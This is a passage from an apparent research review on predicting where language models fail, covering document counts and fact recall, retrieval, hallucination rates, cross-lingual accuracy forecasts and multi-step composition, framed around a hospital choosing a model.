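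GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. The gap between popular and obscure facts was only a few percentage points in storage but often more than 25 points in recall. So frequency still predicted errors in these models, but no longer because they had failed to learn the rare facts.

When the models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. That still left them unable to recall roughly a tenth to a fifth of all the facts. Reasoning helped especially with obscure facts, so it weakens the link between how rare a fact is in the training data and how often models get it wrong. But all the facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training. A fact from an obscure Wikipedia article may still be much better documented than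 one that appears only in a few case reports. The older explanation, that the model never learned the fact, could still hold for facts as rare as those in case reports.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, looked beyond Wikipedia. They searched web pages that a standard quality filter had rejected, looking for pairs of documents that disagreed about the same fact. One pair gave different dates for Mother Teresa's birth, 26 and 27 August 1910. After checking each version against other sources, they asked 32 models 1,094 questions about such facts. The models had no access to documents, and a complete answer had to include both versions.

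The three models with the most complete answers (Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) failed outright on fewer than 3% of the questions, but they gave both versions only about half the time. In the Qwen3.5 family, outright failures fell from 81% to 8.5% as the number of parameters rose from 2 billion to 397 billion. These results make Kandpal and colleagues' extrapolation look much too pessimistic. They overstate its error, though, because a page that a filter rejects may well be about a famous person, and Mother Teresa's birthday is a well-known fact.

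Pan and colleagues also tested whether an open collection can substitute for a secret one. They counted the documents on each side of a disagreement and compared the counts with the results of all 32 models, most of whose developers do not disclose their training data. A one-standard-deviation increase in documents for the more common version was associated with 10 percentage points fewer outright failures. The same increase for the less common version was associated with 15 points more complete answers. Counts therefore still predicted what models would recall in 2026, but a forecaster has to count the documents for each version separately. For a strong model, the total number of documents about a subject barely predicts whether the model will mention a minority view.

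Results also differed widely between subject areas. Averaged over all the models, complete answers ranged from 39% for people, organisations and events to 12% for government and civic affairs and 6% for consumer products. In the two weakest areas, close to a third of answers were outright failures. The hospital wants to predict differences like these between subdomains. Pan and colleagues suggest that they arise because developers train repeatedly on Wikipedia, which covers prominent people better than product prices or vote counts. But this explanation came after the results, and nobody has yet shown that a count made beforehand would have produced the same order.

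Reasoning raised the share of complete answers by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly lowered it for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. In some cases the reasoning treated one version as the consensus, and the answer left out the other.

### Looking the fact up

A model with access to the right document has much less need to remember the fact. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, accuracy rose most for rare facts. Models then did better on questions with fewer relevant documents, as people had, which reversed the usual pattern. A real search engine does not always find the right paragraph. With three paragraphs from a standard keyword search, models still did better than without help at every level of frequency, especially on rare facts, though the search worked slightly less well for rare facts.

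Searching can also turn right answers into wrong ones. When Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 the top search result for each PopQA question, 17% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 10% changed from right to wrong, a net gain of 7 points. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where searching helped, but in only 14% of the cases where it did harm.

Mallen and colleagues then used popularity to decide when the model should search. For each kind of relation, they used a development set of questions to find the number of page views below which searching helped. The model searched only below that threshold. The best version answered 46.5% of PopQA correctly, 5.3 points more than any method that treated all questions alike. This is some of the best evidence that forecasts based on frequency are useful, because acting on them improved the answers. Selective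 searching helped small models much less, since they needed to search almost every time.

*QuCo-RAG* (2025) describes a system that uses document counts similarly. It searches if the entities in a question are rare in the training text, and searches again if two entities in the model's answer never appear near each other there. The reasoning is that a claim linking two such entities has no support in the training text and is probably invented.

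Document counts are still somewhat useful when a model can search. In *NanoKnow*, accuracy still rose with frequency when the model could read a supporting passage, though much more slowly than when it relied on memory. The hospital should therefore expect smaller differences between specialties if its model can consult medical literature. It would also need to count the documents that the search tool can find, not only those in the training text.

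### Guessing when the fact is missing

At best, document counts predict which facts a model will fail to recall, but not whether it will then output "I don't know" or a made-up answer.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, measures accuracy and hallucination separately. It covers six areas, including health and law. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. This is roughly how often the model guesses when it does not know.

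This rate varies widely between leading models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A model that answers more questions correctly does not necessarily guess less on the others. Gemini 4 Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly and guessed on 4% of the rest, so about 2% of all its responses were wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 had a guessing rate of 50% and a net score of 48 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). This implies that it answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% incorrectly, or about eight times as many wrong answers as Argon.

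Developers can change the guessing rate without changing what a model knows. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Some smaller models that reason before answering hardly ever abstain. In *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus got about 70% of long-tail questions wrong and declined to answer fewer than 3%, though the test had only 39 questions.

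A forecast of wrong answers therefore needs both numbers:

share of wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × guessing rate.

Suppose we predict from document counts that a model will fail to recall 40% of the facts it needs in nephrology. If it guesses at 4% of those facts, it would answer 1.6% of questions wrongly, and if it guesses at 59%, about 24%. This calculation assumes that the model guesses equally often in every specialty. If it guesses more often in some than in others, ranking the specialties by wrong answers could give a different order from ranking them by missing knowledge.

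### What the counts miss

An entity linker finds a fact only if the text names both entities in a form it recognises. It may miss a document that refers to Dante as "the exiled poet" and never uses his name. Much professional knowledge does not link two named things. No pair of names represents the judgement that a frail patient should have a lower dose, so a count of entity pairs would help the hospital predict failures on factual questions more than failures on treatment decisions. Kandpal and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to other kinds of task.

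A count of documents also doesn't measure how many times a model is trained on each one. Pan and colleagues point out that developers often give extra weight to sources they consider good, and may train on Wikipedia several times. A fact in one encyclopaedia article could then have more influence than a fact in several forum posts. Some developers also have models rewrite documents that a quality filter rejected, and add the new versions to the training text. If a model writes ten new versions of an article on a rare kidney disease, a count in an open collection will still include only one version.

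Later training can change what a model recalls while the count stays the same. In *PretrainRL*, extra training designed to strengthen rare facts raised the score of the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 from 19% to 63% on the same test. Outsiders usually do not know which subjects a developer has given this extra training, so the hospital's forecast could be badly out of date if the developer had focused on medicine.

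Counts are also the same for questions that use the same fact in different ways. The number of documents that mention both Oasis and the Boardwalk club doesn't depend on which of the two a question asks for, but Calderon and colleagues found that models had more trouble with the reverse question. The extra trouble disappeared when models could pick the answer from a list. If textbooks usually name the disease before its symptoms, a specialty whose questions give symptoms and ask for the disease could therefore be harder than one whose questions do the opposite, even with the same amount of text about each pair.

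Kandpal and colleagues counted facts in text that was almost all English, and they tested BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, only in English. Their counts therefore cannot show whether a model can use a fact in one language when it was trained on that fact in another.

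## Forecasting accuracy across languages

A hospital group that serves patients in ten languages can guess which languages its model handles worst more easily than which medical specialties it handles worst, because linguists have catalogued the properties of thousands of languages and anyone can look up roughly how much web text exists in each. Park and colleagues found that multilingual benchmarks were the easiest kind to forecast from a written description. Most studies of languages predict a model's accuracy on a whole task, but some use the geometry of its activations to predict whether it will recall a single fact in another language.

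### Regression on a language's known properties

Researchers usually forecast a model's accuracy in untested languages with regression. They test the model in several languages, fit a formula relating its accuracy to properties of those languages, and apply the formula to the untested ones. The most obvious property is the amount of training text. Another is typological distance, or how much a language differs from a well-covered one, usually English, in features such as word order and case endings. Many researchers also use the overlap in word pieces, the fragments into which a model splits text. Languages with different scripts share few word pieces.

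Suppose a model has taken the same test in four languages, with these invented results:

| Language | Web pages | Distance from English (0 to 1) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 0.2 | 84% |
| B | 1 billion | 0.6 | 70% |
| C | 10 million | 0.2 | 62% |
| D | 10 million | 0.6 | 52% |

The formula with the smallest squared errors is

accuracy = −1 + 10 × log₁₀(pages) − 30 × distance.

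In the formula, ten times as many pages adds 10 points to the predicted accuracy, and increasing the distance from 0.2 to 0.6 subtracts 12. For an untested language with 100 million pages and a distance of 0.5, the forecast is −1 + 80 − 15 = 64%. If the true accuracy is 60%, the formula is off by 4 points, while the average of the four tested languages (67%) is off by 7. For a language with 1,000 pages and a distance of 1, the formula gives −1%, which is impossible. The four results don't show how accuracy behaves with so little text.

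### Early forecasts for new languages

In *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2020), Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues used regression to predict performance on nine tasks. Their decision trees, which combine many small if-then rules, used six measures of distance between languages and facts about the training data, such as its size and average sentence length. One task was to translate TED talks from 54 languages into English. They measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects how much a translation overlaps with a human one.

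The trees' forecasts had a root-mean-square error of 6.0 points, compared with 12.6 for the overall average and 7.3 for ten translation researchers who saw the same data. This measure gives more weight to large misses than mean absolute error does. Each language appeared only once in the data, so every forecast was for a new language. But each translation system had its own training set of known size, and outsiders rarely know that much about a current model.

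Srinivasan, Sitaram and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting the Performance of Multilingual NLP Models*, studied mBERT and XLM-R, two older models that had each learned from text in about 100 languages. They adapted each model to a task using examples in one language and tested it in others. They then compared forecasts for languages in which the forecaster had seen other results with forecasts for languages it had never seen. The mean absolute errors for mBERT, in percentage points, were:

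| Task | Familiar language | New language | Plain average, new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 6.4 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| Finding names | 9.4 | 15.5 | 13.7 |

Across both models and all three tasks, the plain average beat the regression for new languages in three cases out of six.

The regression was much better at ordering languages than at predicting their scores. In a larger experiment on XLM-R by Srinivasan and colleagues, it correctly predicted whether a new language would score higher or lower than a familiar one 96% to 98% of the time. On two of the three tasks, its numerical forecasts were still no better, or barely better, than the average. Because every comparison included a familiar language, the test doesn't show how well the method would order several new languages.

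In *Multi Task Learning For Zero Shot Performance Prediction of Multilingual Models*, Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried forecasting XLM-R's score on a task in a given language, such as Swahili, by averaging its scores in that language on other tasks. Over 11 tasks, these forecasts missed by an average of 6.0 points, compared with 6.1 for decision trees and 5.5 for a simple linear regression. The best method, which learned from all the tasks together, missed by 5.0.

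In a harder test, the forecaster learned a task only from high-resource languages and had to predict scores in low-resource ones. For XLM-R, both the tree-based method and linear regression did worse than predicting the average score from the high-resource languages. Methods that learned from several tasks did better, but they relied on existing test results for other tasks in the low-resource languages.

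Schram, Beck and Cohn (2023), in *Performance Prediction via Bayesian Matrix Factorisation for Multilingual Natural Language Processing Tasks*, used matrix factorisation, a method from film recommendation. They arranged scores in a table, with training languages on one side and test languages on the other. The method uses the filled cells to estimate a short list of hidden numbers for each language. It then predicts each cell by multiplying the lists for its two languages term by term and adding the results.

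When random cells were missing from a table of results on grammatical analysis, the best version of matrix factorisation, which also used known properties of the languages, had a root-mean-square error of 2.3 points, against 6.2 for Xia and colleagues' trees. When all results for one test language were missing, the errors rose to 6.8 and 10.6. Matrix factorisation has no results from which to learn a new language's hidden numbers, so its forecast has to rely on the known properties. When the missing results were instead for a language that a system learned from, the trees did better, with an error of 8.1 against 11.2 for matrix factorisation.

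### Which properties carried the forecasts

The most useful property depended on the task. In Srinivasan and colleagues' trees, the amount of training text accounted for 83% to 92% of total feature importance for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but only 17% to 27% for labelling parts of speech, where grammatical features and distance mattered more. Ahuja and colleagues also found that the amount of text mattered little for labelling words and more for tasks that depend on meaning.

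Forecasts of a model's accuracy in a language can fail when they are based on the amount of text in that language. Japanese is among the languages with the most text on the web, but XLM-R did badly at labelling Japanese parts of speech after learning the task in other languages. Ahuja and colleagues suspect that this is partly because of how XLM-R splits Japanese into word pieces.

Geographical distance from English was important in all 11 tasks. This could be because neighbouring languages tend to borrow words and grammar from one another. It could also be because the database gives a location for every language but lacks grammatical data for many.

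Forecasts also fail when a new language's data has a property outside the range of the tested languages. Xia and colleagues applied their trees to translation from Mapudungun, an indigenous language of Chile and Argentina, into Spanish, and the forecast was poor. Sentences in the Mapudungun data were much shorter than any in the trees' training data. Testing a varied set of languages should help. Xia and colleagues found groups of five datasets whose scores predicted the rest about as well as the full collection did, and the best groups mixed language families and data sizes. However, they chose these groups using the scores they wanted to predict, so a researcher choosing five in advance would probably do worse.

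### Running a smaller model first

A forecaster can supplement a language's properties with the scores of a proxy, a stand-in for the model that needs less compute. *ProxyLM* (Anugraha, Winata and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two translation models, M2M100 and NLLB, translating between English and 50 other languages. For languages they were not fitted on, decision trees that used only properties of the language and data predicted scores on a variant of BLEU with errors of 9.2 and 12.9 points. Adding the scores of four proxies cut the errors to 3.7 and 4.9 points.

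One of the four proxies was the target model itself, before the extra training whose result was being predicted. With SMaLL-100, a smaller model similar in design to M2M100, as the only proxy, the error was 4.6 for M2M100 but 10.3 for NLLB. Much of the improvement for NLLB therefore came from running NLLB itself.

Anugraha and colleagues also predicted how well Llama 3 and Aya-23, two general language models, would classify users' requests in 51 languages. A proxy with 360 million parameters reduced the prediction error for new languages from 5.6 to 4.4 points for Llama 3 and from 15.5 to 11.2 for Aya-23. A larger proxy, with 560 million parameters, was less useful.

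Other models' scores can help predict a model's score even without a regression. On one of Xia and colleagues' tasks, the average score of other models on the same dataset predicted a model's score with an error of 5.0 points, compared with 12.1 for decision trees that used only the properties of the dataset and language. But getting those scores requires a marked test in the new language. Once the hospital has one, it could usually run its actual model on it, unless that model first needs expensive training.

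### Do the old predictors still work?

Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) made the most direct recent check in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*. They wrote 100 templates for school mathematics problems in 15 languages and generated 20 problems from each template in each language. They modelled the chance of a correct answer with the S-shaped curve used in item response theory. They measured the amount of training text in each language by its number of web pages in Common Crawl, a public collection of web text.

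The amount of text in a language still mattered more than its typological distance from English. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the page count would raise accuracy from 50% to about 68%, while the same increase in distance would lower it to about 44%. Distance was closely correlated with how finely models split a language into word pieces, so the effects of distance and splitting are hard to separate.

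When Enevoldsen and colleagues left out one language at a time, they predicted its average accuracy across models to within 3.2 points. Predicted and actual averages had a correlation of 0.93, so the old predictors still ranked these 15 languages in nearly the right order. For a single model in a new language, the error was 6.0 points, 39% lower than that of a plain average. Adding results from ten templates in the new language reduced the error to 4.2 points.

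The hospital has only one model, and the forecasts were weakest at predicting how models differ. Properties of the languages explained 92% of the variation in difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how unusually well or badly particular models did in particular languages. For example, several large models did much worse in Estonian than predicted.

One of the largest prediction errors was in English, the language with the most text. Apertus-70B, an open Swiss model, answered 23% of the English problems correctly, although the prediction based on its size and the properties of English was 75%. About 40% of Apertus's training text was English, so a shortage of English text is unlikely to explain the error. The average gap between English and the other languages also varied between model families. Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, both trained on about 90% English text, scored 42 and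 25 points higher in English, while EuroLLM, trained on about 50%, scored only 7 points higher. The Apertus models scored 21 points lower in English. The number of web pages in a language is the same for every model, so it cannot predict these differences.

Larger models and models that reason before answering depended less on the amount of text in a language, but neither size nor reasoning reliably reduced the effect of typological distance. If this pattern continues in the largest models, a forecaster should give page counts less weight than they had in older studies. But Enevoldsen and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights, so their results don't measure the gap in the leading closed models.

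*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) tested Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and an older closed model, GPT-4o, on questions about the world's languages, not questions asked in those languages. For all three models, measures of a language's resources best predicted accuracy, distance from English came third, and language family was the weakest predictor. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation* (2026) found that many recent models translated worse between languages with more dissimilar grammar, though the correlation was only moderate.

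Grammatical features may add little to forecasts of how well training transfers between languages when information that is easier to obtain is already used. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (Harmsen, Garst and colleagues, 2026) used 387 grammatical and other structural features of 24 languages to predict how much training a model on one language improves its performance in another. The predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with measured results when one language of the pair was new and 0.41 when both were. A forecast from script, family, region and the size of each language's Wikipedia reached 0.62 when one language was new, and the difference from 0.71 could be due to chance.

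### Problems with the counts and the tests

Page counts are only a rough guide to how much text a language has. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) instead uses the total length of each language's text in a web collection, and assumes that large differences between languages on the web carry over to training data. Enevoldsen and colleagues warn that collections in less common languages contain more unusable and mislabelled text, so page counts for these languages probably overstate how much text a model can learn from. A count for a language such as Arabic also combines widely differing dialects, and a model may do well in the standard written form and badly in the dialect a patient speaks.

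The way a test is translated and scored can change the apparent gap between languages. Enevoldsen and colleagues replaced English currencies, units and names with local ones, because earlier research had found that leaving English units in place inflated scores. They also marked an answer wrong if the scoring program could not find it in the requested format. Models followed the formatting instruction 94.5% of the time in German but only 77.1% in Marathi, so some of the marks lost in Marathi may be due to formatting rather than mathematical errors.

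Models also made more mistakes within their solutions in languages with less text, so formatting does not explain the whole gap. The amount of text affected picking the right numbers out of the problem least, intermediate results more and final answers most. Small losses in accuracy at each step would produce this pattern.

Comparisons across languages are cleaner in mathematics than in medicine because mathematical answers are the same in every language. Recommended drugs, and the tests doctors should run before prescribing them, can differ between regions, partly because populations differ in their risk of bad reactions. A model could therefore understand a patient's language perfectly and still give advice that is right only in another country.

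## Experiments on combining tasks a model can already do

A model may recall who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, yet give the wrong year when asked what year the author of *1984* was born. In 2022, Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 models on two-step questions like this about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. The models often failed questions whose two steps they could answer separately. Their failure rate on these questions is the composition gap.

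The size of this gap matters to the hospital because single steps are easier to test than whole cases. A nephrology question might require the model to judge a patient's kidney function and then choose a dose. If the gap were about the same in every subdomain, the hospital could test the model on single steps and estimate its performance on whole cases.

### Questions with two steps

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) repeated the test on newer models with 18 kinds of two-step task, such as translating a word's antonym into Spanish or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. The models saw ten solved examples and then had to answer directly. Depending on the kind of task, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 failed 20% to 100% of the combined questions whose steps it could do. Across the 18 kinds, how often it got both steps right did not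 correlate with how often it also got the combination right, so step accuracy would not have helped predict which kinds of task this model would do well.

The gap was smaller in larger models. On four of the tasks, it fell from 72% to 39% between the smallest and largest versions of Llama 3, though the last increase in size, from 70 to 405 billion parameters, did not reduce it. Models that reason before answering also had smaller gaps. DeepSeek's reasoning model had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for its ordinary model, and OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

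Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked for the intermediate answer in Llama's activations. When the model translated an antonym correctly, the English antonym usually appeared in its activations before the translation, but they found no sign of the director when it gave the birth year of a film's director. The model could answer correctly whether or not the intermediate answer appeared, and its presence was only weakly related to accuracy, so a forecaster would gain little by checking for it.

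The gap persists in small models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters correctly answered nearly all the individual steps in 20 chains of facts but only about half of the combined questions. When they failed, they typically stopped one step early, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found the same gap when the two steps are in different languages, with models failing up to 18% of such questions despite answering both parts correctly.

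One cause may be that the training text rarely combines the facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) trained models on facts about invented relationships among 100,000 people, and left some people out of the examples that combined two facts. When asked separately, the models could name such a person's friend and give the friend's birthday, but in most versions of the experiment they rarely gave the right answer when asked for the birthday of the person's friend. If this also holds for real training data, a forecaster who counts only the documents about each fact would miss some failures, and would also need to count the documents that combine the facts.

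### Calculations with many steps

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, studied longer tasks by drawing each one as a graph, with a point for every intermediate result and arrows to the results that depend on it. For example, a person multiplying 7 by 49 on paper multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, carries the 6, adds it to 28 (7 times 4), and writes the resulting 34 in front of the 3. The depth of this graph, meaning its longest chain of dependent operations, is four. Dividing the number of points by the depth gives a rough measure of how many results a solver must keep track of at once.

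Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples spelled out every step.

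They concluded that models match pieces of a calculation to pieces they have seen before, without learning the general procedure. They also used this idea to predict which digits of an answer a model would get right. For each output digit, they calculated how much of the uncertainty about it disappears once one knows certain input digits:

relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output digit Y, and H(Y | X) is what remains after seeing the input digits X. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so its relative information gain from those digits is 1. The first digit depends heavily on the first digits. As predicted, models often got the first and last digits right in answers that were otherwise wrong.

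Models can now solve much larger problems. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 97.8% of a set of multiplications right to 15 significant digits with maximal reasoning, and 14.2% with minimal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 42.2% even with maximal reasoning. A forecast of multiplication accuracy would therefore be badly wrong if it assumed the wrong reasoning setting.

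The length of the numbers still matters for some operations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that leading models got more than half of multiplications right with numbers of up to eight digits, while smaller models' accuracy dropped sharply at four digits and all the models failed at 15. The models managed addition with equally long numbers. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers needs about n² small products, whereas addition needs about n carries, so the number of digits is a poor predictor of failure unless one also knows the operation.

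Even addition becomes unreliable if the numbers are long enough. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), most models made some errors when adding 20-digit numbers. Errors in carrying or lining up the digits accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Only a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code had no significant drop in accuracy.

Newer results only partly support the explanation that models match familiar pieces. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) found that small Qwen2.5 models were clearly more accurate on multiplication problems that appear in a collection of training text. Larger Qwen2.5 models made more errors that were exact multiples of ten, as people do when they slip in long multiplication, which suggests that these models were following something like a procedure. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) found that models did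 worse on new sequences of steps the more the positions and pairings of the steps differed from those in training. It warns that many apparent successes at combining steps without writing them out may be due to benchmarks whose test sequences are too similar to the training ones.

### Confirming that a model has the facts

A model that answers a question correctly once may fail when the question is reworded, so a wrong answer to a combined question may result from unreliable recall. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, removed these cases before measuring the gap. Their 390 questions are about the dates of historical events, and each draws on 2 to 11 facts. They counted a question only if the model gave consistent, correct answers to several wordings of every fact and answered each sub-question correctly. The check on wordings removed 15% to 44% of the cases that would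 have passed a check of the sub-questions alone.

Three models recalled single facts about equally reliably, at 88% to 90%, but differed widely on questions that combined two facts. Qwen3-8B failed none of 17 such questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 12% of 25, and DeepHermes-3 failed 47% of 19. With so few questions, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the two Qwen models about one time in five, but it would produce one as large as the 47-point gap between Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes-3 only about one time in a thousand.

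Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to training. Qwen3 had reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, while DeepHermes had learned to imitate written reasoning. But the two models also started from different base models, so Yu and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct different kinds of extra training on the same questions, which combined two or four facts. The failure rates on four-fact questions were:

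| Extra training | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 69.8% |
| Imitating the correct answers | 63.8% |
| Imitating written reasoning and answers | 76.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 24.5% |

Reliability on single facts changed by only a few points, so a test of single facts would not have revealed these differences. The benefit was mostly limited to questions of the lengths used in training. Reinforcement learning on questions with up to six facts reduced failures on eight-fact questions only from 81% to 72%, even with a larger training budget. When the training included eight-fact questions, the rate fell to 36%. It would therefore help a forecaster to know which lengths and kinds of combined question a developer used in training.

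Yu and colleagues examined 251 of the failures and attributed 28% to formatting or scoring rather than to errors in combining facts. The models were also small by current standards, with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

### The number of steps and the kind of combination

The kind of question affected Qwen3-8B's failure rate at least as much as doubling the number of facts did, though each percentage below comes from 5 to 17 cases. Among questions that combined four facts, the model failed 38% of those about which events came after a given one and 93% of those that required sorting events by date. Sorting offers more chances for error, because every event has to be in the right place. On questions about which events fell between two others, the failure rate rose from 41% with four facts to 80% with eight.

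The order of difficulty changed completely when Qwen3-8B reasoned at length. Its failure rate dropped to 4% on sorting questions but was still 53% on questions about which events came later. Its overall failure rates were 29%, 19% and 23% for four, six and eight facts, so the number of facts hardly mattered any more. A hospital that ranked kinds of question by difficulty with reasoning switched off could get the ranking backwards for a model that reasons.

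The kind of combination also mattered in *CDR-Bench* (2026), a test in which models clean up documents by following a list of instructions. Some instructions tell the model to edit the text, and others tell it how to decide whether to keep or reject the document. A model succeeds if its decision and final text both match the output of a program that follows the same instructions. In the results below, a task counts as solved if the model succeeded with at least one of three wordings.

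With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 solved 30% of single edits, 23% of combined edits whose order did not matter, and 14% of those whose order did. The position of a keep-or-reject decision had a larger effect. On tasks with the same steps, GPT-5.4 solved 62% when the decision came before the edits, 25% when it came among them, and 15% when it came after. Part of the drop occurs because a model that correctly rejects a document at the start has no editing left to do. But when the decision depends on text the model has already changed, the model must also keep track of those changes.

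Single-step accuracy was again a misleading guide to where models would fail at combining edits. Models were most accurate on single edits in privacy work, such as removing email addresses, but their accuracy also fell most there when they had to combine edits. Gemma 4's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. On both kinds of combined editing, three models solved almost nothing once a recipe had more than five steps. Reasoning helped most with keep-or-reject decisions, where it added 18 to 20 percentage points for two Qwen models.

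A second part of the benchmark used tasks that require judgement, with people's answers as the standard. Average success fell from 58.8% on single tasks to 30.8% on combined ones. This drop may not mean that combining the tasks made them harder, because a model that succeeds 58.8% of the time on each of two independent tasks would succeed on both only 35% of the time. The drop was 51 percentage points for scoring answers on several criteria, where every score had to be right, and only 4 points for finding and correcting false statements. In the false-statement task, the later steps were so difficult on their own that they limited the combined result.

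These results suggest two ways to forecast accuracy on a combined task. If the task consists of separate judgements that must all be right, the forecaster needs the model's accuracy on each one and a rough estimate of how often the errors coincide. If the model nearly always gets the other steps right when it gets the hardest one right, its accuracy on the hardest step alone is a good forecast for the whole task.

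### Unrelated tasks in one prompt

Combining tasks can cause errors even when no task depends on another. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts and put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of them into one prompt. Accuracy fell substantially on six of eight datasets. The exceptions were OneWordQA and StrategyQA, whose questions need little reasoning. With ten questions per prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

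The likely reason is that models reason less about each question when there are several. Li and colleagues found that the number of reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) for each question followed an approximate power law:

reasoning per question in a group of k ≈ reasoning alone × k^m.

The median value of m was −0.54, so with ten questions in the prompt, each would get about 29% of the reasoning it gets alone. Long and short solutions shrank by about the same proportion, but accuracy fell much more on questions with long solutions, presumably because the short solutions contained more reasoning than they needed. Nearly all the responses were well within the models' length limits.

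A forecaster can use this by running each question alone and recording how long the model reasons. Results from other models are less useful. Within a single model, each question's drop in accuracy at one group size correlated at 0.81 with its drop at another, after correcting for noise. Between models, the average correlation was only 0.24, though it reached 0.56 for two models with the same training recipe. A list of other models' weak areas, otherwise a strong baseline, would therefore work badly here.

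Li and colleagues also trained a simple predictor for each model to estimate, from a question's wording, whether the model would still answer it correctly in a group. They used the predictions to decide which questions to group. This reduced the models' output by 31% on average and lowered accuracy by at most half a point on any dataset. But on three of the harder datasets, output fell by only 4% to 9%. For Claude Opus 5 on GPQA-Diamond, the method saved almost no output and lowered accuracy by 2 points.

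Training also affected these errors. Grouping shortened the reasoning of the open model OLMo 3 by similar amounts after each of three successive training stages, but it reduced accuracy much less after the final stage, which used reinforcement learning. The hospital's simplest precaution is to give the model one patient's case at a time.

### Half-learned intermediate results

In a large model, researchers rarely know exactly which intermediate results a task requires. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, built a small game in which these results are known. In each round, a network receives four weights spread over five slots. The total weight in the first slot determines whether the round is low, middle or high. A high round switches a hidden setting on, a low round switches it off, and a middle round leaves it unchanged. The setting determines the probabilities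 for the next round, which the network must predict.

Tsiokos trained networks only to predict the next round and then checked whether they had learned the totals. A simple classifier could read the first total from the network's activations for 97% to 98% of rounds, but the other totals, which do not affect the prediction, for only 5% to 10%. The networks' average error was tiny, but in three runs of a later version, the networks treated 58, 328 and 87 of the 24,435 possible sets of totals as belonging to the wrong category. Of these errors, 57, 289 and 87 were within about one unit of a cutoff between categories, a region that contains only 4% of the sets.

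If large models have the same weakness, errors should cluster around thresholds. The hospital could include in its test cases close to the kidney function levels at which a recommended dose changes, because an average over typical patients might contain too few of these cases to reveal a problem.

Learning the intermediate result was also not enough. Tsiokos trained other networks to output the totals as well as the prediction. Their totals were right for 79% to 84% of the sets, but the part of the network that made the prediction did not receive them. When he connected the two, the number of misread sets fell by a factor of 1.3 to 17. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar problem in large models. Even when a model retrieves the intermediate answer to a two-step question, its later layers often do not use it.

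Even networks that received the exact totals sometimes failed. The networks had only about 40,000 parameters, and Tsiokos ran each version three times. The results therefore suggest where to look for errors in a large model, but not how common those errors are.

### Predicting failures from the angles between concepts

The most direct attempt to forecast these failures is *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used a model's activations on the separate parts to predict, before running the model on the combinations, which ones it would get wrong. Lu, Zhang and colleagues also presented the work at ICML under the title *Lossy Superposition*.

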